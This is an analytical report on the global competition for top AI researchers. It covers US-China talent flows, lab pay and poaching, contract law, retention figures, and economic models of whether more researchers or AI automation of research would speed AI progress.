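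A frontier lab can easily afford $100,000 for a researcher it badly wants. A university hiring a postdoctoral researcher usually can't, and neither can most new graduates. The fees therefore deter established stars much less than people at the start of their careers, who supply the next generation of stars. There are already signs of this in student numbers. Interface reports that arrivals of Indian students fell by 46% in a year and those of Chinese students by 26%, and 虎嗅网 reports that international applications for doctorates starting in 2026–27 fell by 21%. These figures cover all subjects, and cuts to American science funding probably account for part of the drop.

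Chinese students face further obstacles. A 2020 presidential order bars some graduate students and researchers from China, and Ma has called for its repeal. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China.

MacroPolo used its 2019 data to estimate what would happen if every Chinese-trained researcher in the United States had to go home. The United States would lose 29% of its top researchers, and China would more than double its own number. The same calculation with The Economist's 2025 figures has the United States losing about 35% of its top researchers, but China's number growing by only about 30%, because it already has so many.

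China has made entry easier for young foreign scientists and engineers with the K visa, which they can apply for without an invitation from a Chinese employer. For people already working in Chinese AI, moving may be getting harder. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an article from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, lists travel scrutiny and national security reviews among the factors that now complicate decisions about where to live and work. Any limits China places on travel by AI staff would affect how to interpret its rising retention rate, because the data don't distinguish researchers who prefer to stay from those who stay because leaving is difficult.

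CNA quotes Li, an analyst at Singapore's RSIS, who expects elite researchers and founders to still have the money and contacts to move between countries, while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. That prediction matches the contrast between NeurIPS authors and the wider AI workforce in the United States.

### Is the American lead safe?

The case that the US lead is safe depends on retention. The United States keeps most of its established researchers, whether or not it trained them, and still attracts far more foreign talent than any other country. By Stanford HAI's count, it produced 50 notable AI models in 2025, compared with China's 30.

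Retention only keeps the researchers a country already has, though, and the field is growing fast. If every US-based NeurIPS author from 2019 had stayed and published again in 2025, but nobody had joined them, they would have made up about 11% of the 2025 authors. The actual US share was about a third because new researchers joined them, many of whom came from abroad as students. A country can therefore keep nearly all its researchers and still lose its lead within a decade if new ones go elsewhere.

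Young Chinese researchers increasingly don't need to leave China to do leading AI work. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones. According to The Economist, none of its core contributors held a degree from outside China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the whole team as educated in China. Ten years earlier, an ambitious Chinese student would have had good reason to think that such work required a doctorate in the United States.

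The Economist projects that by 2028 top researchers in China could outnumber those in America by two to one. If the changes of the last three years repeated, China would have about 46% of top researchers and the United States about 22%. But both countries' shares moved more slowly after 2022 than before, and visa policy could change with the next administration. The decline in the American share of published research is well established, but it is much less certain how far it extends to unpublished work inside frontier labs. Half of the researchers on a leaked list of the first staff of Meta's superintelligence lab were from China, so the most secretive American teams may depend on Chinese-trained people at least as heavily as universities do.

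The split of top researchers between the United States and China may matter less for the pace of AI progress than their combined total. Together, the two countries employed 70% of top researchers in both 2019 and 2022, and between 69% and 75% in 2025, depending on the count. These figures support the talent argument's claim that a few countries hold most of the group, but there is less support for its claim that the group grows slowly. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the number of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors rose from about 100 in 2009 to nearly 1,000 in 2018. In 2025 there were more than 13,000. Even if only a small fraction of them could make a major advance, that fraction now comes from a much larger group.

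If researchers move between countries less, progress could still slow because their know-how stays in one place. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education (*Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*) that returning researchers carry tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking. Papers and downloadable models spread much of what a lab has learned, but they rarely record the experiments that failed.

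## How labs compete for researchers

Researchers who change employers within the same country also take their know-how with them. Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. He returned to OpenAI in early 2026 and joined Meta that August, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

Money explains only some of these moves. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that top researchers also care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Employers can use contracts to slow departures, but how well that works depends heavily on where the researcher lives.

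### Pay and equity

A frontier researcher's pay usually combines a salary with equity, meaning shares or rights to shares in the company. The equity typically vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments over four years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. Suppose a researcher joins with a grant worth $4 million and the company triples in value within a year. A quarter of the grant has vested, and the remaining $3 million is now worth $9 million, so a rival has to offer more than that to make leaving worthwhile.

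Many companies make new employees wait before any equity vests, which makes changing jobs riskier. OpenAI dropped its six-month wait in December 2025. Labs also give existing staff retention grants, which are extra shares or cash paid out over time. In August 2025, while Meta was recruiting heavily, The Verge reported that OpenAI had promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, payable over two years.

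Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so labs sometimes arrange for investors to buy them from employees. OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025. Such sales make equity more attractive to recruits, but they also give long-serving employees enough money to leave. A stock market listing like Anthropic's can have the same effect.

Anthropic has competed mostly without matching individual offers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that matching Meta's offers would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's ordinary pay is still high. *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts a junior software engineer's salary at $250,000, plus $125,000 in options, and a senior engineer's total pay at about $562,000. A source told Axios that Amodei has since worried that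 more newcomers are joining for the money than for the mission.

### Compute, mission and freedom to publish

Testing a research idea takes computing power, so researchers care about how much each of them gets. If a lab sets aside 10,000 chips for experiments, 100 researchers get 100 each, but 500 researchers get only 20 each. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described choosing a small, very strong team with a lot of compute for each member, as 刘 reported in *花数百亿美元赌AI，扎克伯格终于等到Meta的翻身仗？* (2026). A promise of that much compute per person gets harder to keep as the team grows.

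Google DeepMind used to be the obvious place for researchers who want to work on open-ended science and publish the results. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month delay for some sensitive papers. In Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026), a former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

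Researchers can also use the bargaining power that scarcity gives them to influence their employers' decisions. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of top scientists who challenge executives and shape policy at OpenAI and other labs. Any deal the companies make with the US government may need those scientists' support.

### Acqui-hires

An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. In the version now common in AI, a large company pays a start-up for a licence to its technology and hires the founders and chosen employees. The start-up's investors get their money from the licence fee, and the start-up continues with the remaining staff. The buyer gets a team that already works together, usually faster than it could complete a takeover.

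These deals can also avoid merger review by competition authorities, though not always. In 2024 the UK regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of most of the team at the start-up Inflection counted as a merger, but allowed it.

A team that worked well in a start-up may not fit into a large company. In late June 2026, Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up. It let them go about three months later, and a spokesman blamed a clash of working styles, according to 전's *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (2026). Meta told Gold, who first reported the news in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (2026), that the arrangement "didn't work out as planned".

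### Contracts in California and the UK

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has treated such clauses as void since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the rule has also covered clauses that people signed in other states. Californian employees can usually also resign without notice, so a researcher can move from OpenAI to Anthropic within days.

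UK courts will enforce a non-compete if it protects a legitimate interest, such as confidential information, and restricts the employee no more than is reasonably necessary. UK contracts also often require several months' notice, during which the employer can keep the employee at home on full pay (known as garden leave). Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some UK staff. A 2023 government plan to cap non-competes at three months had not become law by late 2025, when ministers opened a new consultation.

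A year away from the work sets an AI researcher back a long way, since frontier labs release new models every few months. It also makes the researcher less useful to a new employer, because much of what they know about the old lab's methods will be out of date.

Trade-secret law applies in both places. It forbids people to take confidential files or pass on secret methods, but lets them use their general skills. In AI research, secrets and general skills are hard to tell apart. A researcher who remembers that an approach failed at one lab will probably avoid it at the next, and proving that this misused a secret would be very hard. California courts also refuse to assume that someone will reveal secrets merely because the new job resembles the old one.

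Companies sometimes sue rivals over how they recruit. According to Axios, more than 400 former Apple employees have gone to OpenAI, and Apple accuses OpenAI of using Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. A lawsuit like this is unlikely to bring anyone back, but it may make a rival more careful in interviews.

### Meta rebuilds its AI team

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 to widespread disappointment, and Zuckerberg set out to rebuild the company's AI team. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, came to run the new Meta Superintelligence Labs alongside Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub (The Next Web, 2026). *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) describes the investment as a way to hire Wang and some of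 his best staff. But Meta also got a large stake in a working business, so $14.3 billion overstates what it paid to hire them.

By the end of that month Meta had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from rivals, most of them from OpenAI. Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few people in leadership roles could get such sums, and that the offers were not simple signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of the recruits, called the $100 million story "fake news". The two sides may have been describing the same packages differently, since several years of shares can add up to $100 million without a large upfront payment.

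Later reports gave even higher figures. Kan and colleagues describe pay packages worth several hundred million dollars and sometimes more than a billion. The best-known case is that of Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had offered him up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, including bonuses and assuming exceptional growth in Meta's share price. Meta called that description "inaccurate and ridiculous". Tulloch turned Meta down at first, then joined in October 2025.

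At least eight employees left Meta within two months of the new division's announcement, according to TipRanks's summary of a Business Insider report. Most of them had been there for years, and a spokesperson called some turnover normal. One of the most prized recruits had left by late August and two others reportedly never started, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025). Yann LeCun left in November after Meta asked him to report to Wang. Tulloch stayed until Meta had launched its AI assistant, Muse, in September 2026, according to a source cited in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). If his equity vested evenly over six years, he gave up most of it.

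Meta released the new team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in Meta's own tests, the model competed with the leading models on many tasks but did not beat them overall. Kan and colleagues point out that it did worse on most benchmarks than DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models that anyone could download.

Meta's models then improved quickly. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third, behind two Claude models, on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). In October, Muse Wonder Full scored 56, two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, and three above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some users complained that the Muse Wonder models were much worse at coding and building 3D games than their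 scores suggested. Scores from different months are not comparable. For example, the smaller Muse Wonder model scored 52 in October but 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026).

Meta returned to the frontier within about 14 months of starting to rebuild, but it did much more than hire researchers. It trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. In *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta credits the models' better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which take a lot of compute. Kan and colleagues add that Meta assigned about 3,000 engineers to making training tasks. The recruits probably mattered, since Meta already had money and chips when Llama 4 disappointed, but it is impossible to separate their contribution from the effects of the other changes.

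### Google loses Shazeer and Jumper

Noam Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. He left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release the chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded the start-up Character.AI. In 2024 Google brought him back by licensing Character.AI's technology for a reported $2.7 billion, and he became a co-leader of its Gemini models.

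On June 18, 2026, Shazeer announced he was leaving for OpenAI. Altman replied that Shazeer was one of the people he had most wanted to work with since OpenAI began, according to Moyo's *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer* (2026). Within two days, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, said he was joining Anthropic. Two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him.

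Google thus kept Shazeer for about two years. The $2.7 billion also paid for a licence and the return of his co-founder, Daniel de Freitas. 虎嗅's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gemini caught up with ChatGPT on several tests in that time, so the money was not necessarily wasted. The same article attributes his departure to Google's slow approvals. New conversational products needed reviews from several departments, and each round of changes took months. At OpenAI he leads research on model architecture.

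Google's shares fell by more than 5% the following Monday, and Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, attributes the fall to the departures. Google was worth trillions of dollars, so it lost more than $100 billion in market value. But stock markets were falling worldwide at about the same time as investors changed their expectations of the Federal Reserve, so the departures may explain only part of the fall.

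When they left, Google's models had already lost the top places on leaderboards, and it was releasing new ones more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. The departures may therefore have been a result of Google's struggles as much as a cause. In August, the long-serving chief scientist Jeff Dean and several senior colleagues also left to found a start-up, Discovery Loop. Google's parent company, Alphabet, helped fund it, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), so Alphabet may still profit from their work.

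### From ByteDance to Tencent

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, develops its main AI models in a unit called Seed. Nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed in a year, about 30 of them for its rival Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), which relies on reports in other Chinese outlets. Feng Jiashi, one of those who joined Tencent, now leads its multimodal team, which works on models that handle images and video as well as text. Chinese law permits non-compete agreements of up to two years if the employer pays compensation, but this evidently did not stop the moves.

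Recruiters say senior DeepSeek researchers now ignore offers below 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year. Pay jumped in late 2025, after a large technology company offered engineers at leading start-ups three times their salaries. The start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them. Recruiters benefit when people believe pay is soaring, so these figures may be closer to the best offers than to typical ones.

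Tencent also lost people. It merged two of its model units in July 2026, and in November a chief research scientist resigned less than nine months after joining. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's teams have reportedly been much more stable. The 70 departures from Seed show that it is losing people to a direct competitor, but we can't tell whether the rate is unusual without knowing how many specialists Seed employs.

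### Who keeps their researchers

The most recent figures on moves between labs come from Zeki, a data company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan published Zeki's findings in August 2026. The table adds older retention figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which cover employees hired over the previous two years. Fortune (2025) also reported these figures.

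| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | 80% | 67% | 64% | 78% |
| Hires per departure (Zeki) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | 3 in 2025 | about 2 in mid-2026 |
| Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 (Zeki) | 152% | 97% | | 27% |
| Share of people leaving DeepMind who went there, past 12 months (Zeki) | 25% | 14% | 21% | |

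DeepMind had about 12 hires per departure in early 2023, so its position has worsened a lot, although it is still growing. The ratio exaggerates differences in loyalty, however, because it also depends on how fast a lab is expanding:

hires per departure = 1 + growth rate / departure rate

If two labs each lose 10% of their staff in a year, the one growing by 150% makes 16 hires per departure and the one growing by 27% makes 3.7. Assuming that growth in 2025 matched the average since 2022, Anthropic's ratio of 22 hires per departure implies that it lost about 7% of its starting headcount that year, and OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 implies a loss of about 21%. Anthropic still looks better at keeping people, but the gap is smaller than the hiring ratios suggest.

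Flows between two labs need a similar adjustment. SignalFire found that for every engineer who went from Anthropic to OpenAI, eight went the other way. OpenAI had about two and a half times as many employees as Anthropic in late 2023, so if engineers had left each lab for the other at the same rate, the ratio would have been about 2.5 to 1. The remaining difference suggests that engineers preferred Anthropic, or that Anthropic was hiring much faster for its size.

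### Why labs bid so much

Scarcity is the obvious explanation for the enormous offers. *The AI talent war just escalated* (Lacsina, 2026) reports that the analyst Gil Luria told Reuters, "There is so much demand for limited AI research talent." Few people have run a very large training project, and nobody can learn to do it from textbooks alone. The rise in pay at Chinese start-ups fits this explanation, since it affected a whole class of engineers and not just a few stars.

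But pay also depends on what a lab stands to gain. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that when one person's work can serve a very large market, small differences in ability can lead to huge differences in pay. Meta executives estimate that running a one-gigawatt cluster for a year costs about $15 billion, so a researcher who made that cluster 1% more productive would be worth $150 million a year. The gains from a successful product can be larger still. Meta's shares rose by nearly 30% in September 2026, the month it launched Muse, which added hundreds of billions of dollars to its value.

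Researchers' pay depends heavily on who is bidding, as a comparison between countries shows. A $300 million package spread over four years comes to $75 million a year, about 27 times the top Chinese figure of 20 million yuan. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since DeepSeek's researchers built R1. Meta had far more money to spend and more to gain from catching up.

Labs are probably paying researchers partly for their knowledge of rivals' methods. Meta took most of its first recruits from OpenAI, then the leading lab, and Chinese companies now look almost exclusively for people who have completed whole projects at top labs. Amodei complained that Meta had passed over equally talented colleagues, which also suggests that offers did not depend on ability alone, though as a rival chief executive he is not a neutral judge. Inside knowledge and skill are hard to separate because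 researchers gain both by working on a frontier model. Labs make this knowledge scarcer by keeping it secret, and hiring each other's staff is one of the few ways to get it.

Labs can make record offers to researchers without speeding up AI progress overall. Suppose a researcher would speed up the next model equally at either of two labs, and each lab would pay up to $400 million for that speedup. Competition could push the offer close to $400 million, but the field as a whole would gain nothing from the researcher's move.

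### When moves change the overall pace

A move between labs can still speed up the field if the researcher gets more done in the new job. Shazeer may be an example, if OpenAI lets him test ideas and release products without months of reviews. People who leave to found start-ups may also pursue ideas that a large lab would never fund. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for his own company.

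Researchers who change labs bring unpublished know-how with them, such as which experiments failed. This helps lagging labs more than leading ones, so its main effect may be to bring more companies to the frontier. Progress speeds up if those companies find new improvements, or if competition makes the leaders work faster.

Frequent moves also interrupt projects and break up teams that took years to learn to work together. If a tenth of researchers changed labs each year and each had to wait six months before working again, the field would lose about 5% of its research time. California's rules prevent most of this waiting, while the UK's may keep teams together for longer.

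High pay can eventually increase the number of researchers. Physicists, mathematicians and traders can retrain within a year or two, while a new doctoral student needs about five years. But the same pay draws away the professors who would teach those students. According to 新智元, Anthropic hired Jelani Nelson, the head of computer science at Berkeley, in July 2026.

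## Whether more researchers would speed up AI research

High pay may draw more people into AI research, but they also need chips to test their ideas. A lab that hired ten times as many researchers tomorrow would still have the same amount of compute. The argument that scarce talent limits progress assumes that advances depend on a small group of people whom nothing can replace. The argument is weaker the more that compute, ordinary engineers and AI can replace top researchers.

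### People and compute as inputs

Economists study questions like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. For AI research the main inputs are labour and experiment compute, the computing power a lab spends on trying out ideas, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula. If both inputs have equal weight, it is

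research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity measures how easily a lab can use one input in place of the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are called substitutes, and inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements. At zero they are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

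The table shows what happens to output, starting from 1, when a lab adds researchers but no compute.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to 1 / (½ / compute + ½ / labour). With compute fixed at 1, increasing labour from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Adding more labour shrinks the second term towards zero, but the first stays at 0.5, so output can't more than double.

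### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected each company's headcount, wages, chip rental prices and training compute, which gave them 27 observations, one per company per year. Then they looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to staff.

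The first estimate used plain FLOP as the measure of compute. As the price per FLOP fell, labs bought so much more compute that wages became a smaller share of research costs. Labs behave this way when compute and researchers are substitutes, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

They then counted how many experiments near the size of a frontier model each lab could run. If a lab's research compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to staff, even though chips have become cheaper. Labs kept paying for them, and wages fell as a share of costs, which suggests that people and experiments are complements. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero, taken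 literally, means that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The right measure depends on what labs can learn from small models. Plain compute is the better measure if test models can stay the same size while frontier models grow, but the number of experiments is better if test models have to grow too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that supports counting experiments. Better pretraining methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A lab that tested only on small models would therefore underrate some of the best ideas.

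Counting experiments instead of raw compute also answers an objection to low elasticities of substitution between compute and labour. The objection is that experiment compute has grown perhaps a hundred-millionfold since 2012, much more than research labour, and nearly all that growth would have been wasted if the two were strong complements. But if experiments have to grow with frontier models, labs needed most of the extra compute just to run as many experiments as before.

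The data are too weak to settle the matter. Labs don't publish their research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in that fraction wouldn't matter if the true fraction were constant. But the assumption also keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, and they accept that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts include people who do no research, and the method treats all staff as equally able.

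Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a reply to the view that compute will hold research back, quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs complement each other. Epoch AI added that inputs elsewhere in the economy are often complements.

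The best test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper test, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Researchers in the Georgetown survey worried more about talent than compute, but the survey is only a rough substitute because few respondents could have had a frontier lab's resources.

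### What labs spend on finding out what works

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data, and models it never released.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed similar spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending, because chips often sit idle between short runs.

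Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI looks very different from Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research used a third as much compute as training, probably because Epoch AI counts only the last run behind each released model as training.

OpenAI's spending has kept rising. Epoch AI put its research and development compute at a projected $9 billion for 2025 and reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026.

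Researchers' pay is a smaller share of costs in AI than in most research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. Labour makes up around 70% of spending on research and development generally, according to US government figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

A lab that spends its money well will hire until another dollar of wages buys as much progress as another dollar of compute. An input's share of costs then measures how much research effort responds to it. Hiring 10% more researchers would add about 3% to research effort if labour's share is one third, and about 7% if it is 70%. If labs also pay researchers for inside knowledge of rivals, as they probably do, the true response is smaller than the labour share implies.

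### Returns to research effort

More research effort may not bring proportionally more progress, because people duplicate each other's work and tend to find the easy ideas first. One measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a lab can reach the same capability with less training compute. The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

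The estimated return on research effort is about 1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, but so have research staff and the supply of AI chips. Progress has been fast and steady partly because labs have kept adding researchers and chips.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating the return. According to Whitfill and Wu, the three found that the return might be above 1, but their evidence was imperfect and varied by field.

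All these figures are for research effort as a whole, and hiring raises only the labour part of it. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, worked with yearly growth rates of 0.85 for labour, 1.3 for compute and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency (a rate of 1.1 means roughly tripling). They gave compute a weight of two thirds. Research effort then grew at

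⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

and the return was 1.1 / 1.15, or a little under 1. If only labour grows, a third of that return is left, about 0.3.

With a return of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers while holding compute fixed would eventually make algorithms about 25% more efficient than they would otherwise be. The field gains that much in less than three months at its current pace. This rough calculation assumes an elasticity of 1, but it suggests that a shortage of average researchers is not what limits progress.

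### The case for a few exceptional people

The talent argument is about the best researchers, though, who may do something that average ones can't. Much of their value lies in choosing experiments. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion in 2024 on compute for everything other than final training runs. If one person's judgment had let OpenAI skip a tenth of that work without losing anything, the company would have saved $450 million.

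In the production function, good judgment works like extra compute, because the same chips yield more useful results. At an elasticity of 0.5, someone who made every experiment twice as informative would raise a lab's output by a third. The gain is larger in labs with more ordinary research labour. With ten times the labour and no more chips, the same person would raise output by more than 80%.

Top researchers also have unwritten know-how, which a new colleague may need months of expensive trial and error to acquire.

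Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. That work requires skill and patience, but many people can do it. Anthropic sells AI that does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the claim, but the claim fits the steady pace of algorithmic progress quite well. If a few rare insights drove most of the gains, progress would probably be more uneven.

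### How soon rivals catch up

Rivals need months to match the leading labs' models. They should need years if the labs owed their position to know-how that only a few people had. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download), was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. DeepSeek built R1 with a team trained in China, and Meta returned to the frontier within about 14 months of starting to rebuild.

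However, catching up is easier than leading. Denain and Wu list several ways for followers to avoid costly experiments. Sometimes it is enough to know that something is possible. Followers can also read papers, hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves, or train on its answers, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation.

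If followers skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax spends 22.6%, compared with OpenAI's 9.6%, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's figure. Much of MiniMax's training compute probably went into its video models, and without them its share also falls to about 12%. Three companies are too few to show how much experimentation followers avoid.

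The three-month gap therefore measures how long a lead lasts after an advance. It doesn't measure how much later the advance would have come if the people who made it had been doing something else. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that labs use internally before releasing them. Still, the speed of catch-up is strong evidence that know-how doesn't stay with a few people for long. A lab that loses a top researcher may lose its lead, but the field as a whole probably loses much less.

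### How much research AI already does

AI could weaken the talent argument much more than extra hiring does, because a lab can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports a figure of 90% from Anthropic's prospectus.

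AI can write most of the code without doing most of the work. A typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March it asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produced estimates of 1.4 to 2 times, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

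Even if each researcher really became four times as productive, research would speed up by less than a factor of four. In the production function, with equal weights on labour and compute and no extra compute, four times the labour yields 1.6 times the output at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, twice the output at 1, and 2.25 times at 2.

AI models have improved rapidly on tests of research skill where a program can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

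In a more open-ended test, Anthropic asked teams of Claude agents to work out how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

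AI labour also uses up compute, the input it is supposed to make up for, because a lab can't run experiments on chips that are busy running coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That is good evidence that OpenAI finds the agents useful, although the share may have started out tiny.

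### Could AI research speed itself up?

Better AI makes research faster, which leads to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong this loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7.

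Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points also double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Even if researchers' output quadrupled over those 16 points, which is a generous estimate, it rose by about 9% per point, below the threshold. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be growing, so the loop may have become stronger since.

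AI may also speed up only some parts of research, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then slow. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity. No matter how good AI becomes at improving this code, it can at most double the code's speed.

### Anthropic's plan to automate research

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, on October 26, 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

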